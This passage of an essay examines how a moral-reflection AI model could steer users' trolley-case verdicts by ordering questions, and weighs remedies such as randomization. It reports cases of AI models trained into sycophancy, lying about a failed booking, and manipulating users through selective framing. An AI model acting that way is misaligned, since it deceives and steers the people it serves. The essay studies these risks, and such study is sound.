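An assistant could have a similar effect on its users. Suppose that half of them would approve of diverting the trolley after thinking about it alone, half would disapprove, and the assistant talks each of them into the opposite verdict. Half would still approve, so a developer who compared approval rates with and without the assistant would see no difference, although everyone had changed sides. An assistant might learn to do this if its developer measured success by how many people changed their minds. The coin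 in the chess example picks a goal, not an order, so the example doesn't show what randomizing the order of the cases would achieve.

### What the user would have concluded otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Say a machine is told to pursue the goal written in a certain envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the machine can only read it, but if someone will write it an hour from now, the machine can write its own goal first. If the machine must instead pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody turned the machine on, it gains nothing by writing its own message, because that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

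In this counterfactual method, designers choose a default policy, a fixed way of behaving, and define the goal as what the learning process would have produced under that policy, regardless of what the learner actually does. In the grid experiments, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was the one she would name. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary program asked the father because he was closer. Its predicted average score was 5.2 points, but it earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The program with the counterfactual goal asked the mother and earned 5.0.

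In a conversation about the trolley cases, the assistant would have to take the woman's real view to be the verdict she would have reached in some default conversation. This removes one reason to steer, since nothing the assistant does can change which verdict counts. But that verdict depends on the default, and is more likely to be approval if the default conversation opens with Switch than if it opens with Push. The method does not specify which default to use, just as nothing in the grid experiments makes the mother a better judge of careers than the father.

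A default of no conversation would avoid choosing an order, but the assistant would have to defer to the opinion the user held before the reflection she asked for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to a similar proposal, which judges an AI system's actions by the preferences people would have developed without it. Such a system can't count any change it makes to those preferences as an improvement, even when it is one.

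The assistant also can't observe what the woman would have concluded in a conversation she did not have. To predict this accurately, it needs to know how she responds to each order, which is also what it would need to know to steer her. The method could therefore make an assistant less inclined to steer, but developers would have to make the assistant better at steering for the method to work.

A fixed goal does not prevent the assistant from changing the woman's mind either. If its task is to bring her to the default verdict, it has a reason to pick whichever order will get her there. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he has never pursued it, and he would come to hate being a poet if he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into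 poetry and so into preferences he does not have now.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that can influence the preferences it serves. They find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. One cautious objective allows an action only if the person would rank it at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences they might end up with. This could permit a conversation about the trolley cases, because the woman might be glad of it whatever she concluded. But the assistant could not use this objective to choose which case to raise first if she would end up preferring whichever order she was given.

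#### Limiting influence instead of removing it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems which structure an interaction are "never neutral", and they try to limit influence rather than eliminate it. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, and require the distance d between them to stay small at every time t:

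d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ δ

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, and δ is the largest permitted difference. A second limit applies to the total difference over the whole interaction. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would do. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline involves a value judgment.

This rule does not require anyone to identify the woman's true view, which is an advantage over the counterfactual method. But it compares expected preferences, so it can miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions. If all four kinds of user are equally likely, opening with Switch and opening with Push lead to the same expected verdict, so the distance between them is zero even though the order decides the verdict of half the users.

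*Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests a more practical check: asking people about their priorities before the conversation, separately from the assistant, or again some time later. Asking later could show whether a shift has faded, but asking beforehand is less useful here because a questionnaire about both trolley cases has to put one of them first.

### How training can favour an order

In the cases so far, the assistant would steer the user only if it had a stake in her verdict. Training can create such a stake unintentionally. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated replies more common.

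Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about such training. Let g be any measurable feature of a reply and r the reward the reply receives. In an idealized version of the training, the average amount of g changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward, Z is the average of e^(βr), and the covariance is taken over the replies the model gave before this training. The feature becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in replies with a higher value of e^(βr). Shapira and colleagues apply the result to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. But g could just as well record whether the assistant opens with Switch.

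A small preference among raters can then have a large effect. Suppose a model opens with Switch half the time and Push the other half, and conversations that open with Switch earn 0.1 more reward. With β = 10, training raises the share that open with Switch from 50% to 73%. With β = 30, it rises to 95%. This can happen even if nobody involved has thought about order or cares what users conclude about trolleys.

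It is not known which order raters would prefer. People who start with Push tend to judge the two cases more alike, so they may feel less tension between their answers and enjoy the conversation more. People who start with Switch may enjoy discovering a distinction they had not noticed. The order can raise the score of a whole conversation through everything that follows from it, but if people score each reply separately, it can raise those scores only through the appeal of the individual questions.

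The evidence that training rewards agreement is much better. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as their theory predicts.

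OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can happen in a widely used product. In April 2025 the company released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations, and users in a trial liked it. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

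A reflection assistant that learned to please users in this way would not need to say it agreed with them. If a user seemed inclined to approve of diverting the trolley, it could raise the cases in the order least likely to change that opinion. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. This would be hard to adapt to moral questions, where developers have no agreed list of false beliefs. The penalty also relies on a detector of agreement, which they warn may miss agreement conveyed by selective framing. A detector that checked one question at a time would be even less likely to detect an order that favoured the user's opinion.

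Williams and colleagues found that an assistant can steer users with questions alone. In one of their simulations, a booking assistant received poor ratings when it admitted that a booking had failed. Some versions learned to lie about the failure, and others learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated and the model was small by current standards, so the study shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't establish how often it does.

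If such training produced an order, it would be hard to say whether the order's effect on the user's verdict was merely foreseen or intended. The developer and the assistant may have no plan for that verdict. But training would have favoured the opposite order if it had led to verdicts that earned better ratings, so the assistant fails the test of whether it would have made the same choice had the effect been reversed. The woman has much the same reason to object as she would if someone had planned the effect, because the order was selected for its effect on her rather than its value to her thinking.

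Developers could test whether an assistant adapts the order of cases to a user's opinions by giving it the same request from users who hint at different opinions and checking whether it opens with different cases. They could also set the opening cases before the assistant learns anything about the user, so that it can't match their order to her opinions. This would make the conversation less responsive, since the most useful next case often depends on the reason she has just given.

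## Whether randomizing the order helps

Developers could also choose the first case by tossing a coin. The assistant then can't match the order to the woman's opinions, and nobody picks which way the order moves her. A coin toss also passes the test of whether the choice would have been the same if the effect were reversed. But the order she gets can still affect her, and the average judgment over many tosses need not match what people think of a case when they see it alone.

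### A coin toss between two orders

In the five-case trolley experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, 68% of people approved of diverting the train in Switch when it came first, and 32% when it came last. If a fair coin had determined which of these two orders each person saw, the expected approval rate would have been

½ × 68% + ½ × 32% = 50%

Of the people who judged Switch alone, 85% approved. The same calculation for all five cases gives these approval rates:

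| | Push | Trap | Redirect | Run Over | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-to-Push order | 24% | 48% | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Push-to-Switch order | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% | 32% |
| Coin toss between the two | 22% | 34% | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| Case seen alone | 20% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 85% |

Choosing the order by coin toss gives an approval rate close to the isolated one for Push, but 26 to 42 percentage points too low for the other four cases. Weighting the coin couldn't reproduce the isolated rates for those four, because approval was lower in both orders than when people saw the case alone. For example, if Switch came first with probability q, its expected approval rate would be 32 + 36q percent, which can't exceed 68%.

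The size of the shortfall is uncertain because only 20 people judged each case alone. Adding the 25 who began the series with Switch gives an approval rate of 76% (34 of 45). But even if the true figure is 68%, the average under the coin toss is 18 points too low. The coin toss only halves the average effect of the order on Switch.

Randomizing the order would cancel order effects only if the two orders moved people equally far from their isolated judgment in opposite directions. In the legal experiments, people judged every case more harshly when another case came before it. Randomizing the order there would have made the average verdict on each case in a pair harsher than the verdict on that case in isolation.

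Even if the isolated judgment is not the right target, that doesn't support using 50%, which is only the midpoint between two groups that disagree.

Tossing a coin to choose the order does limit the assistant's influence. In the earlier example of 100 users, an assistant that recognized each kind of user could produce anywhere from 50 to 90 approvals by choosing the order for each one. With a separate coin toss for each user, the expected number is 70, halfway between the totals for the two orders, and the assistant can't use the order to change it. But the developer still chooses whether to randomize, and one who wanted fewer approvals than the Switch-first order produces could randomize for that reason.

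### Many people and one person

Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents about Switch, and they respond as the participants did. If everyone gets the same order, they will all be subject to the same bias, and approval will be around 68% or around 32%, depending on the order. If a separate coin toss decides each resident's order, approval will be around 50%. The number who get Switch first will typically differ from 500 by about 16, but this random variation changes the overall approval rate by only about half a percentage point.

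Randomizing also lets a pollster measure the order effect. Kang describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 in which half the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's and the other half rated Gore's first.

A company whose assistant talks to millions of people has a similar reason to randomize. One fixed order could shift public opinion on a moral question without the company intending it. Randomizing the order separately for each person would make the shift smaller and prevent anyone from choosing its direction.

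The woman in the example has the conversation only once. If her verdict on Switch depends on the order, the coin toss determines it, and no second conversation offsets the effect. Randomizing gives her less reason to complain about the assistant, but no more reason to trust her conclusion. Researchers who test language models can avoid this problem because they can present the same questions to a model in both orders without the first attempt affecting the second. Wasson and colleagues describe this as standard practice.

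### Candidates' names on ballots

Elections are the best-known real-world use of random ordering. In the United States, state and local laws determine the order of candidates' names, and MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* lists party and random lottery as the most common methods. Soule (2026) reports in *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?* that Florida gives the top position to the party that won the last governor's race. California listed incumbents first until 1975, when it began ordering names by a randomly drawn alphabet.

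Some places rotate the names on the ballot, so different candidates come first in different districts. Rotation also lets researchers estimate how many votes a candidate gains from being listed first. In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, Koppell and Steen studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, where the order rotated by precinct. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates received a larger share of the vote when listed first than in any other position. In seven of those contests, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin of victory.

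The effect is usually smaller in general elections, where voters know more about the candidates. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues found in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* that being listed first in the 2016 presidential election gained Donald Trump 1.7 percentage points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. They also review a study of Ohio's 1992 elections, which found a significant advantage in 48% of races, averaging 2.33 points. The average across all races was probably lower, because this figure excludes races without a significant effect. Two of the researchers received pay from New Hampshire political campaigns, including a co-author's campaign. Part of the study served as expert evidence in a case that led the state's Supreme Court to require rotation of candidate names.

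Other researchers doubt that the first position always helps. MIT Election Lab describes a study of California's 1998 general election, which found that some candidates lost votes by being listed first and that being last helped candidates as often as being first did. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found that order affected only minor-party candidates in California's general elections. MacInnis and colleagues reply that this analysis used data with many entry errors and did not account for each district's political leaning.

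Drawing one random order for a whole election means nobody chooses who benefits, but the same candidate is still first on every ballot. Australia began assigning positions at random after 1984, and according to Democratic Audit's *There are costs and benefits to rotating the names of candidates*, this did not completely eliminate the problem, so researchers suggested rotation. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025) also recommends adding rotation where possible, so that every candidate comes first on some ballots. Similarly, a developer who drew one random question order and gave it to every user would leave a shared bias in place.

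Voters also need to be able to trust the draw. The Center for Civic Design prefers a bingo cage or a lottery machine to a computer program, because people can watch how it works. A user cannot check this way whether an assistant's order was random. Ordinary software could make the draw before the conversation starts and keep a record for auditors, so that the language model cannot pick the order or repeat the draw.

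Rotation is fair to candidates because they compete for the same position and each gets it equally often. Switch and Push do not compete. The woman is choosing between approval and disapproval, and shuffling the cases does not give those two answers equal advantages. The comparison fits better when an assistant presents arguments for and against a single act. A coin toss could then decide which side comes first, and over many users each side would benefit equally.

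Even on a ballot, rotating the order of the names makes the total fairer but doesn't improve anyone's choice. A voter who picks the first name because it is first has no better reason for her vote than she would have without rotation.

### What the assistant still controls

Even when the order is random, the developer or the assistant still chooses which cases are in the pool. If the pool contains only Switch and Push, half of all users see Switch first. If it contains all five trolley cases, only one user in five does, and the others have already judged at least one case that people tend to find less acceptable. A developer could therefore lower approval of Switch by adding such cases, even if the shuffle is fair.

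The form of the question also matters. In *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) gave 100 people six scenarios in which someone could kill one person directly. One group said whether the killing would be right if it saved 50 others, and answered yes in an average of 4.0 scenarios. The other group said how many lives the killing would have to save to be right, and in an average of 5.6 scenarios their answers implied that saving 50 would be enough. An assistant that asked "how many?" instead of "is it right?" could make a user seem more willing to sacrifice people, whichever case came first.

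The assistant usually doesn't choose its follow-up questions at random. If the woman says that diverting the trolley is right because it saves more lives, a useful next question challenges that reason, and the assistant has to choose which challenge to raise. It also decides when to stop. If it kept raising objections until she changed her mind and then ended the conversation, it would favour the opposite of her first answer.

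#### The number of possible orders

Five cases have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. Wiegmann and colleagues tested two of the 120, with 25 people each. At 25 people per order, testing all 120 would take 3,000 people, and testing every order of ten cases would take more than 90 million. So the 50% average applies only to a coin toss between those two orders, and nobody knows what a full shuffle of the five cases would produce.

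Rotating the list, so that each order starts one case later than the last, would require only five orders, but each case would keep nearly the same neighbours. If the list started with Push and ended with Run Over and then Switch, for example, Switch would come right after Run Over in four of the five orders. Ten suitably chosen orders are enough for each case to come right after every other case equally often. This balances the influence of the case immediately before, but not of everything earlier.

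#### Cases that depend on each other

A random order can also put cases in confusing positions, as it can with names on a ballot. Alaska rotates candidates' names at random, so in the 2026 Senate race some voters could find two candidates named Dan Sullivan next to each other, which made it easier to vote for the wrong one.

In a conversation, the steps of an argument often depend on each other. The Loop case is hard to explain to someone who hasn't read Switch. Trap helps a person find out whether physical contact matters to her, but only if she can compare it with Push. An objection makes no sense before the argument it answers. Shuffling such steps would remove one kind of influence, but it would also make the conversation worse.

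Developers could keep dependent steps together and shuffle only the groups. Six steps arranged in three fixed pairs have six possible orders instead of 720. But someone still has to choose the order within each pair, where the effect of one case on the next may be strongest.

### Showing cases side by side

An assistant that shows two cases together and asks for both judgments at the end may not avoid the order effect. Reading both cases in advance did not remove it in Lombrozo's experiment, and comparing cases also changes judgments.

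Barak-Corren and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to one of three situations. When the only possible action was to divert a boxcar, killing one person to save three, 75.5% said they would do it. When the only possible action was to drop someone through a trapdoor to save five, 41% said they would. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to act in only one. In this group, 45% chose to drop the person, 37.2% did nothing and only 18.1% diverted the boxcar.

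The third group had three options instead of two, and someone who approved of both acts would have a good reason to choose the one that saved more people. The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% therefore does not mean that most people came to think diverting was wrong. The result is stronger evidence about the doctrine of double effect, which favours diverting over dropping, because the option that only this doctrine supported was the least popular when people had to choose between the cases.

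Landy and colleagues asked for ratings, which avoids the problem of the extra option. Their 305 participants rated killing one person directly to save 100, killing one indirectly to save five, or both. Higher ratings meant more right. Among people who saw only one kind of killing, the direct one averaged 0.13 and the indirect one 1.32. Among people who saw both together, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. This was one of the results behind the ranking reversal in *Moral preference reversals*, but the main change was that a clear preference for the indirect killing disappeared, and the preference for the direct one was very small.

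Lemli and Landy (2025) found a similar effect for medical decisions in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. They described pairs of cancer programmes in which one saved more patients and the other spared patients an unpleasant symptom, such as migraine. People who saw the programmes one at a time rated them about equally ethical, while those who saw each pair together preferred the one that saved more lives. Only 126 of the 249 participants passed a comprehension check, but the findings were the same when everyone was included.

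One explanation is that a survival rate is hard to judge without another to compare it with, whereas anyone can see that a migraine is bad. If so, people who compare the programmes are using information they would otherwise neglect, which favours showing them together. But a number may also get more attention than it deserves because it is easy to compare. An assistant that always showed cases side by side would probably lead users to give more weight to the number of lives saved, so this format is not neutral either.

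### Returning to earlier cases

Another possibility is to ask the woman to judge each case separately and then return to both. The best evidence for this comes from *Fallible but improvable* (2026), in which 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. In 62% of the pairs, people gave the two cases different ratings. Everyone then judged the cases again in one of three ways:

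| How people judged the cases again | Average fall in inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs made fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 38% | 52% |
| Both on one screen, after a prompt to check for consistency | 48% | 51% |

Inconsistency here means the total difference between the ratings in each pair. Seeing the cases together reduced it significantly more than seeing them one at a time. The prompt showed people their first answers and asked whether those answers were consistent, but the further improvement from 38% to 48% was not statistically significant. Some inconsistencies remained even after people openly recognized them.

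These results fit the trolley experiment in which people could revise their first answer. Returning to early cases is easy, requires no knowledge of the user, and has better evidence than the other remedies. But it only reduces the effect of order, and nobody has tested whether several rounds would reduce it further.

The drawback is that people may make their answers agree without thinking about them. *You're allowed to be inconsistent* calls this false consistency. In its example, Carol says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 should get five years in prison. She would naturally give a banker who steals $10 million about ten years, but feels bound by her first answer and says life. An assistant that pressed Carol to be consistent could strengthen the first question's influence.

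This risk is greater with the trolley cases, because someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect can consistently approve of Switch and reject Push. The assistant should therefore ask the user whether she sees a difference that matters, and leave her free to keep both answers.

### Warning users and letting them choose

The assistant could tell the woman that people who begin with Push tend to approve less of diverting the trolley. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a warning reduces the order effect. In the closest evidence, the consistency prompt added no clear benefit once people could see both cases together, and the instructions to reflect did not help philosophers. A warning about a specific bias might work better than either, but there is little reason to count on it.

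Warning people about order effects could also do harm. A woman who is told that seeing Push first makes people judge Switch more harshly may raise her rating of Switch to compensate, even if the order had not affected her. Such a specific warning also requires research on the particular cases, which doesn't exist for most moral questions. A more general statement, such as "you might have answered differently had we started elsewhere", avoids pointing in one direction but tells her less about how the order may have affected her answer.

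Users could also choose the order themselves. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor favours a setting that leaves the person in charge as much as possible, letting them decide what to ask the adviser and when to finish. This gives the assistant less opportunity to steer users, and users who chose the topics have less reason to feel managed.

But an order affects a person's judgment even if she picked it herself. She also has to choose from short descriptions that the assistant writes, and these have to be listed in some order. MacInnis and colleagues note that even when people are told to pick an option at random, they lean toward the one they consider first. Randomizing the list would be a sensible precaution, though it has the same limits as any other random order.

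### Using several guides

People may need someone else to notice where their views conflict. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United Kingdom, with 814 and 1,623 participants. In both, people were more likely to recognize an inconsistency in another person's judgments than in their own. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see this as a reason to ask others to scrutinize our moral views.

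The woman could show her answers to a second assistant or a friend, but neither can give her a fresh start. If one assistant begins with Switch and another later begins with Push, she will have already judged both cases before the second conversation. Assistants built on the same model or trained in similar ways may also overlook the same things, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

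A better use of the finding might be to pair her with someone who went through the cases in the opposite order. Each could look for what the other had missed, and neither would have to pretend the cases were new. This would take more time, and she would have to share her moral views with a stranger. It is also untested, and the more persuasive partner might simply talk the other into agreeing.

### Simulating the user

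If an AI system could simulate the woman accurately, it could take copies of her through the questions in many orders, as Gloor imagines, and report how often the copies agreed.

The evidence so far is discouraging. Language models that imitate particular people are usually called *digital twins*. In 19 studies, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's answers with those of twins given each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation was 0.20, so a twin's answer accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal information.

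The twins were also too rational. If a simulation of the woman reasoned more consistently than she does, it would show too small an order effect, and the assistant might wrongly tell her that the order made no difference. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) lists cognitive biases among the things researchers should not simulate without specific evidence that the simulation works.

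A simulation can also look accurate on average without matching any individual. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models reproduced the direction of several effects seen in people but did not reliably reproduce their size. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models predicted people's personality scores, their predictions were often close to what they would have guessed for anyone. The clearest exception was GPT-4, which is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

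Better simulation would also make the assistant better at steering her. Developers could reduce this risk by running the simulations in a separate system that shows the results to her but not to the assistant. She would still have to hand over a great deal of personal information.

### Calling a verdict unsettled

The assistant could instead tell her that her view of Switch is unsettled, while treating her view of Push as firmer. This is honest about what order experiments show and doesn't require anyone to identify the right order. It also fits Gloor's suggestion that a reflection procedure may be unreliable in some way when different runs of it end differently.

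The experiments describe groups, so they don't show which people's verdicts depend on the order. Approval rates of 68% and 32% imply that at least 36% of people would change their verdict with the order, but up to 64% might not. If the assistant called everyone's view of Switch unsettled, it could be wrong about most people. It could instead say that many people's verdicts on Switch depend on the order and that the user's may too. For unstudied cases, it could only say that it doesn't know whether the order matters.

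An assistant could also misuse the label by applying it mainly to conclusions it opposes. To prevent this, developers would need to choose a criterion in advance, such as a minimum difference between orders in a published experiment, and apply it equally to judgments of approval and disapproval.

Some people may not want to leave the question open. If there is no correct time to commit to a conviction, as Gloor thinks, a person who learns that the order of the cases affects her verdict may reasonably decide to keep it. Others have to act before they can settle the question. If the woman's question were about her father's treatment, the assistant could help her compare the reasons that seemed strongest after each case, but she would still have to choose.
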